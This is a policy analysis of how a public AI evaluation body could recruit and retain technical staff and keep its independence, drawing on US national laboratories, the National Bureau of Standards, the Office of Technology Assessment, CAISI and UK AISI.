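AI companies want to hire most of the people best able to judge a model like the hypothetical Model K. A public AI laboratory could avoid civil-service pay rules by employing its staff through a contractor, but the pay figures suggest this would help much less than it helped the atomic laboratories in 1947.

### Who leaves and who never applies

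Laboratory staff as a whole do not leave at an alarming rate. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) covers contractors at seven nuclear weapons sites with about 55,000 employees. Between fiscal 2018 and 2023, most sites lost 5 to 12 percent of their staff each year, and retirements made up a quarter to more than half of the departures. Departures peaked in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were quitting their jobs. At the sites that set staffing targets, staffing never fell below 93 percent of the target. Between 80 and 93 percent of people offered jobs accepted them.

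Those figures combine physicists with factory workers. The best figures for computing staff alone are much older. ASCAC, a committee that advises the Office of Science on computing, collected hiring data from five laboratories for the year to May 2014 (ASCAC 2014). Berkeley lost 8 percent of its computing staff and had 56 open positions for a staff of 206. Oak Ridge lost 7.6 percent and had 87 openings for a staff of 379. Both laboratories had about one opening for every four people and took around 110 days to fill each one, while employers in general took about 50 days to fill a science or engineering job that needed a PhD.

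The weapons laboratories lost fewer people, just under 5 percent a year, but took far longer to hire. Los Alamos took 263 days on average and Livermore 311, although Livermore's figure may include job advertisements left open indefinitely. Security clearances probably caused much of the delay.

A laboratory's attrition rate can also look healthy when the people it most wants never apply. ASCAC's *Can the United States Maintain Its Leadership in High-Performance Computing?* (2023) cites a 2021 survey of 1,358 people with new computing PhDs from North American universities. More than half went into industry, and 22 went to a government laboratory or agency, including two of the 298 who specialized in AI. The survey predates ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed.

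Length of service is harder to interpret. About 70 percent of Livermore's 8,800 employees have been there for ten years or less, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). This could reflect high turnover or the laboratory's rapid growth early in the decade. Los Alamos added a net 5,000 people in five years, its director said at a meeting covered by AIP. At Sandia, staff were leaving disproportionately after three to seven years, according to a remark by its director in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). That pattern is more worrying because it takes a weapons scientist about that long to learn the job.

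### Pay for a new PhD and a senior researcher

The main civil-service pay scale has a cap of $197,200 for 2026, according to OPM, the federal personnel office. In the San Francisco area, a new PhD in a research job would typically start at grade 12, on $111,896. Grade 15, the highest, reaches the cap there at the third of its ten steps. Without the cap, the tenth step would pay about $240,000.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is a good comparison because it is in the same pay area. Its *Bridging AI with Scientific Simulations* (2025) advertises a temporary postdoctoral job at $138,480, and its *Machine Learning Software Developer* (2026) offers up to $222,564 at the higher of two levels.

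Argonne National Laboratory pays less, partly because the Chicago suburbs are cheaper to live in. It advertised an AI robotics postdoc at $72,879 to $121,465. Its *Autonomous Infrastructure and Robotic Science Lead* lists a salary of up to $181,350 for a lead scientist.

For AI companies, the table applies the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of two and five times the federal cap.

| Employer | New PhD | Senior researcher |
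|---|---|---|
| Civil service, San Francisco area | $111,896 | $197,200 |
| Livermore | $138,480 | Up to $222,564 |
| Argonne | $72,879 to $121,465 | Up to $181,350 |
| AI company, by the Federation's estimate | About $394,000 | $986,000 or more |

On these figures, a new PhD would earn $27,000 more at Livermore than in the civil service, which is 9 percent of the gap between the civil service and an AI company. For the senior researcher, Livermore would close 3 percent of the gap. The comparison is a little unfair to the laboratories because the company figures include stock and bonuses, while the others include only salary. Livermore may also pay some of its most senior scientists more than this advertisement offers. But neither point comes close to explaining a difference of more than $700,000 a year.

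The Federation of American Scientists gives no source for its multiples, so they need checking. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) quotes a 2020 Department of Energy report on pay at the largest internet companies. Strong new computer science graduates there regularly received more than $300,000 a year in salary, bonus and stock. That is about $370,000 in 2025 dollars, or 1.9 times the present cap. A senior engineer or research scientist could earn seven figures, at least five times the cap even before adjusting for inflation.

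The Federation's estimate is therefore plausible. But neither document uses payroll records, and both make a case for spending more on public research, so their examples may come from the top of the market. The stock a company promises can also turn out to be worth much more or much less. The gap in base salary seems to be smaller. ASCAC put it at under 50 percent, based on anecdotal evidence, and one weapons contractor told GAO that it could compete on salary but not on bonuses and stock options.

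A public body could not afford to match the full package for many people. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At the Federation's rate for senior researchers, hiring ten of them would use the full $10 million.

### What a contractor can and cannot change

Livermore's contractor sets its own pay scale, so it can offer a software developer 13 percent more than almost any civil servant can earn. But the government pays for those salaries and wants some influence over them.

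According to GAO, the contractor at each weapons site compares its salaries every year with those in surveys that NNSA has approved, and the results determine how much it can raise pay. Any change that increases costs or sets a precedent also needs NNSA's approval. When one site asked to give fathers paid leave, officials had to consider whether every other site would want the same. NNSA's guidance lists more than 40 kinds of personnel action that need approval or review, and up to nine officials or offices may have to look at a request after the personnel branch has seen it.

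NNSA tries to decide on requests within 60 days, but one contractor said an answer could take three to six months. GAO couldn't establish who was right because NNSA did not track how long decisions took. The branch that reviews the requests was short of staff. Federal law also limits how much of any one contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse, although agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

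Raises may help the laboratories retain staff. In 2022 NNSA let contractors increase salaries mid-year, and attrition fell from more than 10 percent to about 8 percent in 2023. NNSA officials credited the raises, but attrition also fell in industry and the rest of government that year.

For an AI laboratory, the choice of salary surveys used to set pay could matter more than the exemption from the civil-service scale. If the surveys covered universities, engineering firms and other laboratories, the AI laboratory's pay would follow theirs, however much AI companies offered. The sponsor could agree in the first contract to include AI companies in the surveys for a small number of jobs.

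Employing staff through contractors may do more to keep jobs filled than to raise pay. The Department of Energy's nuclear cleanup office, which employs civil servants to oversee contractors, had 17 percent of its positions vacant in 2024. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the vacancy rate reached 45 percent at the end of fiscal 2025, a year when the administration was cutting the federal workforce. The 2024 rate is therefore a fairer comparison with the weapons contractors, which had no more than 7 percent of their planned positions vacant.

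### What the laboratories offer besides money

The 2020 report quoted by the National Academies recommended that laboratories compete on mission and culture because they could not compete on pay. The laboratories have several such attractions, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Unusual machines seem to attract researchers. In the 2021 survey, four of the 21 new PhDs in high-performance computing, the field of supercomputers, went to a government laboratory or agency. That is 19 percent, compared with less than 1 percent of the AI specialists. The numbers are tiny, but the difference is large and easy to explain, because the laboratories had some of the best supercomputers in the world. AI researchers have less reason to come for the computers, since companies now own the largest ones for training AI models. Researchers who want to apply AI to physics or chemistry are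 an exception, because Argonne's X-ray source may matter to them as much as its supercomputer.

Secret work appeals to some technical staff, but its clearance requirements exclude many others. Livermore's machine learning developer would build AI agents that look for weaknesses in the software that runs power plants and factories, and would help analyze malicious code aimed at them. A security researcher might well accept lower pay to do that. But the job requires a high-level clearance, and therefore American citizenship. In ASCAC's data, 38 percent of computing staff at Berkeley and Oak Ridge were foreign nationals, compared with 5 to 7 percent of technical staff at Los Alamos and Livermore. Of the people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada from 2010 to 2013, 41 percent were neither American citizens nor permanent residents. An evaluator that required all its staff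 to hold a clearance would rule out a large part of the field, whatever salary it offered.

The evidence that freedom to publish attracts technical staff is mostly opinion. The Federation reports, without giving numbers, that many top industry researchers have been looking for university jobs, despite drastically lower salaries, because they want more research freedom. ASCAC also thought that laboratory scientists had more intellectual freedom than those in industry, though it found that autonomy in laboratory careers had declined. Livermore expects its AI postdoc to publish in peer-reviewed outlets and pursue some independent research. An evaluator might not be able to promise as much, because its best material would come from companies that want to keep it secret.

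Job security was once a clear advantage of laboratory work, but scientists can no longer count on it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's machine learning job lasts at most six years for anyone who does not already have a permanent post there. Livermore has advertised a permanent job with the same salary range, so an outsider who takes the temporary one gets no extra pay for the risk. In July 2025 Berkeley's director told staff to expect layoffs by October (Marshall, 2025, *‘Unavoidable’ layoffs coming to DOE lab*). ASCAC suggested advertising the laboratories' pensions, but Livermore's recent job advertisements mention only a 401(k), a retirement savings plan that many companies also offer.

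Postdoctoral jobs are probably the most useful recruiting tool. They let a laboratory judge someone's work before offering a permanent post, and they reach people who have not already committed to industry. In the 2021 survey, 11 percent of new computing PhDs took postdocs at universities. ASCAC argued that they would be good recruits because a company job was evidently not their overwhelming first choice. Livermore's AI postdoc can last up to three years and does not require citizenship, although a 2025 law bars most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A public AI laboratory could start such a program quickly, and it would bring in capable young researchers, but not people who had already run a large training project.

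Few of these attractions are still exclusive to public service. Universities offer freedom to publish, and a nonprofit such as METR can compare models from competing companies. But they cannot easily offer both access to secret evidence about how a weapon works or what a foreign government is planning and an official role in deciding how to respond. A biologist who wants to know whether a model could help a real weapons program therefore has a good reason to work for the government, while a researcher who wants to understand neural networks may not.

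### Planning for people to leave

One engineer who left a national laboratory for Microsoft argues that the government could stop trying to retain technical staff and write staffing plans that assume constant turnover. There is already a model for this. When the Department of Energy buys a large supercomputer, the laboratory that will run it hires postdocs to prepare scientific software for it, and many of them later move to industry. If the government wants people to stay, the engineer would make laboratory careers more attractive with sabbaticals and joint appointments. The engineer thinks promising better work-life balance would not help much, because highly motivated people overwork wherever they are and many technology companies also offer reasonable hours.

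The National Academies list work-life balance among the reasons people stay, along with respect and hard problems. Neither side has much evidence beyond experience. But the engineer's argument does not depend on which side is right, because pay several times higher will eventually attract many people whatever their hours.

The two government evaluators have hired people who had worked at AI companies, which seems to be evidence against this pessimism. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department replaced Burns during onboarding,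 so his willingness to take a government salary was not the obstacle.

These cases show that a government can recruit a few leading people, but not that it can keep them for 20 years. The cases may also be unusual. Someone who has spent several years at a successful AI company may have enough savings to ignore the pay cut, while a new PhD with debts may not. Senior recruits also get influence over a new institution that the thirtieth person to join does not. An evaluator could therefore reasonably hope to attract well-known leaders but might still have to plan for its other staff to leave.

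Whether the evaluator can sustain that turnover depends on how fast it hires. If every researcher stays for three years and the evaluator starts looking for a replacement only when the job is empty, a job that takes 110 days to fill, as at Oak Ridge in 2014, will be vacant 9 percent of the time. At Livermore's 311 days, it will be vacant 22 percent. With fixed terms, the evaluator knows the departure date in advance and can recruit early, which avoids most of the vacant time if applicants are willing to wait.

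Turnover also does less harm in some jobs than in others. A weapons scientist who leaves after five years takes knowledge that may have no use elsewhere and that a successor will need years to acquire. A researcher who joined an evaluator from an AI company three years ago may know less about current training methods than their replacement. The evaluator would still need a permanent core staff to maintain its records and remember why earlier tests failed.

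### Secondments, fast hiring and conflicts of interest

A federal agency can also borrow staff from universities, FFRDCs and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for up to two years with a possible extension of up to two more. These staff can stay on their home employer's payroll, so their pay does not have to follow the civil-service scale. The Act does not cover ordinary companies, so agencies cannot use it to borrow from the employers with the most experience of frontier models.

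ASCAC suggested joint appointments between laboratories and companies, partly because the company's share of the salary would narrow the pay gap. It expected these to suit only a few people and warned about conflicts of interest. The conflict is small for someone who maintains free scientific software that both employers use, but it would disqualify someone who tests AI models, since a researcher could hardly independently judge a company that paid part of their salary.

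Hiring former company staff creates a milder version of the same problem. The Federation notes that top researchers may own shares in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, so a researcher with OpenAI stock would have to sell it, get a waiver or avoid working on OpenAI's models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

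Future employers are a harder problem than past ones, especially if the evaluator plans for turnover. The same law covers any company with which an official is negotiating for a job. If researchers spend the last six months of a three-year term looking for work at the companies they have been testing, the evaluator loses a sixth of their time on those companies' models. Even before negotiations begin, a researcher may hesitate to embarrass a likely employer. Employees of an FFRDC are not federal officials, so its contract would need its own rule. The rule could require researchers to report job negotiations immediately and wait some months before joining a company whose model they had just assessed. A long wait would discourage applicants, and the evaluator might have to pay people during it.

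Recently retired industry researchers would avoid part of this conflict if they had sold their stock. ASCAC proposed hiring retired experts part-time to teach younger staff, as Japan often does. AI probably has few recent retirees, but a red team needs only a handful of people for a few months a year.

Special hiring rules can speed up recruitment, but they can also cause resentment. In 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. Its two anonymous sources said that the agency had rushed the hiring, and that colleagues feared Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks from AI, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation replied that Christiano was extremely qualified for the work on weapons risks that the president had ordered, and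 that the government should celebrate fast hiring. We can't tell from two anonymous sources how widespread the anger was. But NIST's reputation depends on careful measurement, and its scientists had some reason to worry about who would represent it. An open competition with a short deadline might have met both concerns.

A House bill to write CAISI into law would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center can employ. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap in June 2026 but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number.

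### Staff who test models and staff who train them

The right number depends heavily on what the institution does. Training a large model takes people who can keep thousands of processors working together for weeks and notice early when a run is going wrong. In April 2026, Argonne National Laboratory advertised for a *Staff Scientist* to work on post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model after its initial training. The laboratory wants experience with large-scale or distributed training and significant experience with standard machine learning software. It offers $94,486 to $147,399, between a quarter and two-fifths of what the Federation thinks a new PhD can get from an AI company. The job is attractive to a researcher who wants to work on scientific models, but a laboratory that tried to build a general-purpose frontier model would need many such people, with the skills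 that AI companies want most.

Testing AI models requires a wider group of staff, including chemists who can tell whether a model's advice about nerve agents would work, security specialists who can attack its safeguards, and statisticians who can say how much a test result means. AI companies hire these people, but so do universities, hospitals and engineering firms, most of which pay less than $986,000. The weapons laboratories already employ chemists and security specialists, many with security clearances.

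An evaluator still needs some people who have trained large models. Without them, it might not notice that a company had chosen a flattering version of its model to submit, or know which training records to request. If five of its 40 technical staff were such experts, paying them the Federation's senior rate and the other 35 an average of $200,000 would cost about $12 million a year. Paying all 40 the senior rate would cost more than $39 million. A contractor-run laboratory could adopt the cheaper plan if its sponsor approved five very high salaries, while an agency bound by the civil-service scale would have to find five experts willing to work for a fifth of what they could earn elsewhere.

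## Before-and-after comparison: government technical bodies when administrations change

A public AI evaluator could hire the right people and still lose its director, funding or freedom to publish after an election. In 1953 a new administration forced out the head of the National Bureau of Standards, then reinstated him. In 1995 a new majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment. CAISI has stayed open under the second Trump administration, but it has lost two directors in 2026 and no longer publishes its findings.

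### A battery additive and the National Bureau of Standards

The National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, later became NIST, which now houses CAISI. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, product tests for other agencies took about 1 percent of the bureau's budget in 1952. Only $25,000 of that paid for tests for regulators such as the Post Office, which pursued mail fraud.

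A California businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold a powder called AD-X2 that was supposed to revive dying car batteries. Chemists at the National Bureau of Standards found that it was a mixture of two common salts, and their tests showed no benefit. In 1952 the bureau's director, Allen Astin, agreed to a new test based on a procedure Ritchie supplied. Staff put the powder in half the batteries, and only Astin knew which half. A panel that included Ritchie's own people inspected the plates and could not tell the treated batteries from the others. Ritchie said the bureau had departed from his procedure, and he kept lobbying Congress.

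President Eisenhower took office in January 1953. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had been on the board of a company that used the powder and liked it. On March 4 an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered the bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. A department official told the bureau to burn every copy of its pamphlet on the subject, but settled for locking them away. A bureau employee photographed the test data in case it disappeared. On March 24 Sheaffer asked for Astin's resignation. Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place."

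Weeks was within his rights. The director served at the president's pleasure, although no administration had used that power before. (Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, resigned in 1951 under fire from a House committee, according to NIST.)

As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. The official in charge of the bureau's work on guided missiles and fuzes for the military warned that it would be useless within a year if people left for industry. Scientific societies and newspapers also protested.

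Weeks also needed help from the people he had offended. The law that set up the bureau required a Visiting Committee of outside scientists to review it every year. One member, Detlev Bronk, was also president of the National Academy of Sciences, which Weeks wanted to investigate the battery tests. Bronk refused unless Astin stayed on temporarily. Weeks agreed on April 17, the day before the resignation was due to take effect. He reinstated Astin on August 21, 144 days after the forced resignation according to *The Astin Case* (Physics Today, 1953). Astin remained director until 1969.

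The academy called the bureau's battery testing excellent in its report, but the report came out two months after Astin was reinstated, so it cannot have saved him. Martin (2025), a historian of science, attributes the outcome to the scientists' campaign and to Astin's evident decency, which won over even a hostile committee chairman. The Visiting Committee at first considered using the dispute to get a director it liked better, but defended Astin once its members saw what was at stake.

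The bureau also had losses. In September 1953 the government moved 2,000 of its weapons staff to military laboratories, on the advice of a review committee that thought this work had grown too large. The bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products. Ritchie went on selling the powder, and apparently nobody lifted the ban on the battery pamphlet. The bureau could drop the work that had angered a secretary because that work was a tiny part of what it did, whereas testing companies' products is nearly all an AI evaluator does.

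### Congress closes the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because its members were tired of relying on the president's agencies for technical advice. The office produced about 750 reports and other papers. Its formal protections were much stronger than the bureau's. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a governing board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, which appointed the director for up to six years. The office also had its own annual appropriation from Congress, which provided $21.3 million for fiscal 1995, or about $45 million in 2025 dollars.

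Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994. By March, Connie Mack, the senator in charge of the budget for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), had announced that he meant to end the office's funding, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). AIP reported in June that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. The OTA received less than 1 percent of that $2.4 billion, but closing it would provide about a tenth of the savings. Vic Fazio, a Democratic congressman who tried to save the office, recalled in The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA* that opponents saw it as "a symbolically important entity to get rid of."

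Some of the critics' arguments were better than symbolism, including that the office took too long to be useful in a fast-moving debate, that some of its reports were biased, and that other organizations could do the same work. The House voted to give the office's functions and $15 million to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close it. The office closed on September 29, according to *In Memoriam* (1995), a statement to the House by Houghton, a Republican who had wanted to save it.

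Congress never repealed the office's authorization, the law that allowed it to exist but did not fund it. The House voted to give the office $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. By then GAO was doing some of the same work. It had produced 16 technology assessments since 2002 and was planning to expand a new technology office from 49 analysts to 140. Congress evidently still wanted this kind of advice, but it took 24 years to start replacing the office on a similar scale.

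The Office of Technology Assessment depended heavily on people who could lose their positions after an election. Committee chairs and the office's board could request studies. A change of majority brought new chairs, and after the 1994 election the House never formally appointed its half of the board. The law also barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so no outside researchers relied on its equipment.

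### CAISI's first three years

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, without a law from Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help with its guidelines, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025).

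President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety soon after returning to office in January 2025 but left the institute open. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. Two weeks later, news organizations reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. The plan covered the whole agency and doesn't show how many people the institute actually lost. But the institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, so it could have lost most of them under a rule that would remove only some recent hires from an older agency.

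In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" passed off as national security and said the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation." The center continued testing models, and published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026.

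The trouble over CAISI's leadership began in April 2026 with the removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom Commerce officials had picked as director. The officials said they had replaced Burns while he was still being onboarded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The accounts differ on who made the decision, which matters more than whether Burns had finished onboarding. If Transformer is right, the White House let its hostility to a company that CAISI tests influence who leads the agency.

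The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. In the same month Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. The invitation became public only in October, when The Information reported it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized that report. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website on the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

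On June 2 Trump signed an order on AI and security, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. The order also called for a voluntary scheme to let the government see new models up to 30 days before release.

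A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. Officials were increasingly worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Such duplication would put the center at risk, since it was a central argument for closing the Office of Technology Assessment.

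The security concern is reasonable, but the government could have removed the dangerous details or delayed the reports and still told the public what CAISI had found. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on June 26 asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible." He praised the National Security Agency's expertise but pointed out that CAISI's DeepSeek reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

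Fall left in July after three months as director. Johnson writes in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no reason and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

On September 29 Trump issued a directive on "super intelligence," his preferred name for AI. It applied only to federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). CAISI was renamed for the second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one seems to have been about vocabulary, not what the center should do.

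News came in October that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November, two former officials were saying that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) included their account, given anonymously to protect people still working there. The center still had no permanent director and was still not publishing.

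### The case for closeness to the White House

A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Events earlier in the year support this. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, in which CAISI's tests counted for little.

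ABC News reports that some people also think proximity would bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Congress has not funded it generously so far, and an office with the president's backing usually gets cooperation from other agencies more easily. Some of the evidence on weapons and cyberattacks is secret, so the center has to work closely with security officials wherever it is located.

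The critics fear that officials will change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has reported this happening to a CAISI finding, but the center publishes nothing, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice. A more specific reason for concern is that Cairncross, one of the two people the center's officials are to report to, was among those who told it to stop publishing.

Leaving the center where it was would not have solved this problem. In 1953 the commerce secretary himself forced out Astin, and the Commerce Department locked away the pamphlets. Being in the Commerce Department does not guarantee an evaluator's independence, but a firm right to publish could, even if the evaluator advised the White House every day.

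### UK AISI under a new government

UK AISI is close to those in power and also publishes its work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulation, although it has no regulatory powers.

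A Conservative government founded the institute in late 2023, and Labour won power in July 2024. The new government kept it but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Meyer reports that the government also narrowed the institute's work, saying it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation. Both countries dropped the word "safety" from the name within four months of each other and moved toward security, but only the American body then lost its freedom to publish.

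The British institute, UK AISI, has far more money than CAISI and more than three times as many staff. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure, while Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios differ because ABC News counts only the $10 million that Congress appropriated, while Transformer also counts this year's half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million. Both comparisons put the British budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to CAISI's future funding because the loan will run out.

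The safety information published by OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic on Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. It has some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, so a lack of money or of permission to publish is a more likely explanation than a lack of talent.

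On December 1, 2026, the British institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without help in every run they completed. The typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute noted that it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. An American buyer or senator can read all this, but cannot read about any similar test CAISI may have run that month.

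Britain may find this easier because the companies are mostly American. A British minister has less to lose than an American secretary would if the institute embarrasses OpenAI. The CAISI reports that Budd praised were also about a foreign company. A harder test of British independence would be a damaging report on a company the British government was counting on for growth.

### The national laboratories in 2025 and 2026

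The national laboratories went through the same change of administration as CAISI, but with far more money. Argonne alone costs about 80 times as much as CAISI, even counting the loan, and Congress increased its Office of Science funding for 2026 although the administration had wanted to cut it.

The laboratories' staff were less secure than this suggests, as the buyouts at Argonne and the layoff warning at Berkeley showed. Contractor employees do not have federal probation periods, so the method of dismissal planned for NIST could not have applied to them directly. But their jobs still depend on federal money, and a laboratory has to prepare for a possible cut even if it never happens.

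Federal employees at the Department of Energy probably fared worse. Nearly half the positions in its nuclear cleanup office were vacant by the end of fiscal 2025, which shows how quickly an administration can shrink a civil-service office without abolishing it.

The laboratories also survived when Congress abolished their sponsor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in the 1970s. They passed to its successors and kept their sites, contractors and machines. CAISI might not survive if the Commerce Department stopped supporting it, because it has little besides its staff for another department to take over.

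### Which protections go with survival

The table sets five possible protections beside what happened to each body. "Facilities" means equipment or programs that others would have trouble replacing.

| | Bureau of Standards, 1953 | Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | CAISI, 2025–26 | UK AISI, 2024–26 | DOE laboratories, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own law | Yes | Yes | No | No | For some programs |
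| Own appropriation | Yes, within Commerce | Yes | $10 million, within NIST | No, part of a ministry's budget | Yes, through many programs |
| Contractor employs staff | No | No | No | No | At 16 of 17 |
| Facilities | Yes | No, barred by law | Few | Some test networks | Yes |
| Regional support | Little | None | None | None | Strong |
| Survived | Yes | No | So far | So far | Yes |
| Free to publish afterwards | Not on batteries | Until it closed | No | Yes | Yes, except secret work |

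Having its own law is a poor predictor of whether a body survives. The Office of Technology Assessment had one and was the only body that closed, while CAISI and UK AISI have lasted without one. Transformer argues that a law would help insulate CAISI from political influence, and bills now before Congress would provide one. A law would at least stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center with a memo. Congress had to vote to close the Office of Technology Assessment, and the office's supporters came within a few votes of saving it in the Senate. But a law that only establishes an agency does little to protect it once its funding is gone.

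A separate appropriation may be a weakness for a small agency. In 1995, anyone looking for savings could see on a single budget line how much closing the office would save. The laboratories' money comes through many programs with different supporters, so cutting all of it takes far more work. CAISI's $10 million is part of NIST's budget, which makes it a little less visible but also leaves CAISI dependent on an agency with many other things to pay for.

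Facilities fit the pattern better. The bureau's missile work gave its staff's threats some weight, and outside scientists need the laboratories' machines. Nobody lost access to a machine when the Office of Technology Assessment closed. Contractor employment and regional support fit even better in the table, but only the laboratories have them, and the laboratories also have nearly all the other features. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of contractor employment from the effects of facilities and regional support.

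The five cases are also weak evidence about the other protections. Only the Office of Technology Assessment closed, so anything it lacked will look like a protection. It was also the only one of the five that worked for Congress, which alone could explain its closure. These cases are well known because something dramatic happened, so they leave out agencies that shrank quietly or kept going without incident.

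The two AI bodies are also very young. The Office of Technology Assessment grew from 42 staff in fiscal 1974 to 151 in fiscal 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would have seemed to be thriving then, but it closed 18 years later. A much better test would list every federal technical office open on the day before each of several changes of administration, then check which ones were still open four years later, with what budget and under whose control.

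### Surviving without independence

CAISI has survived but no longer speaks publicly, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment kept publishing until it closed. An agency can survive by avoiding work that annoys its superiors, as the Bureau of Standards did when it gave up product testing. That was tolerable for a measurement laboratory, but it could be worse than closure for an evaluator, because companies could cite government testing as reassurance while nobody outside knew what the tests had found.

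Independence therefore needs its own protections. The most useful one in 1953 was the Visiting Committee, even though it could only give advice. Its members did not work for Weeks, the law gave them a reason to be involved, and Weeks needed the academy's cooperation. A similar committee for an AI evaluator could be allowed to read unpublished reports and tell Congress when officials had withheld one. That would not force anyone to publish, but it would make withholding a report harder to hide. The committee would still depend on its members being willing to challenge officials, and on the government needing something from them.

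## Structural comparison: what changes when private companies own the expertise

A right to publish is of little use to an evaluator that cannot examine the models. In AI, that access depends on the companies, and this dependence is the most serious objection to treating the national laboratories as a precedent. The laboratories developed in a field where the government owned the material, controlled the knowledge and was the only important customer. AI companies own the best models, most of the computers and most of the expertise, and they sell to almost anyone.

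### The atomic monopoly and how it ended

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* established the government's position. It made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, including any produced later. The commission compensated private owners. Nobody else could own a plant that made such material, unless it was a research facility too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to transfer the ore once mined. Only the commission could make atomic weapons or authorize others to make them, and it delivered them on the president's orders.

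Congress treated knowledge in much the same way. "Restricted data" covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, no matter who had worked it out, so a physicist with no government job could create restricted data by doing a calculation at home. Sharing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Inventors could not patent an atomic weapon and had to report the invention to the commission.

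Companies had a good deal of expertise even then, which is why the government hired DuPont and AT&T. But the companies could not apply it to atomic energy without the Atomic Energy Commission's material and permission. An AI company can train and sell a model without help from a public laboratory.

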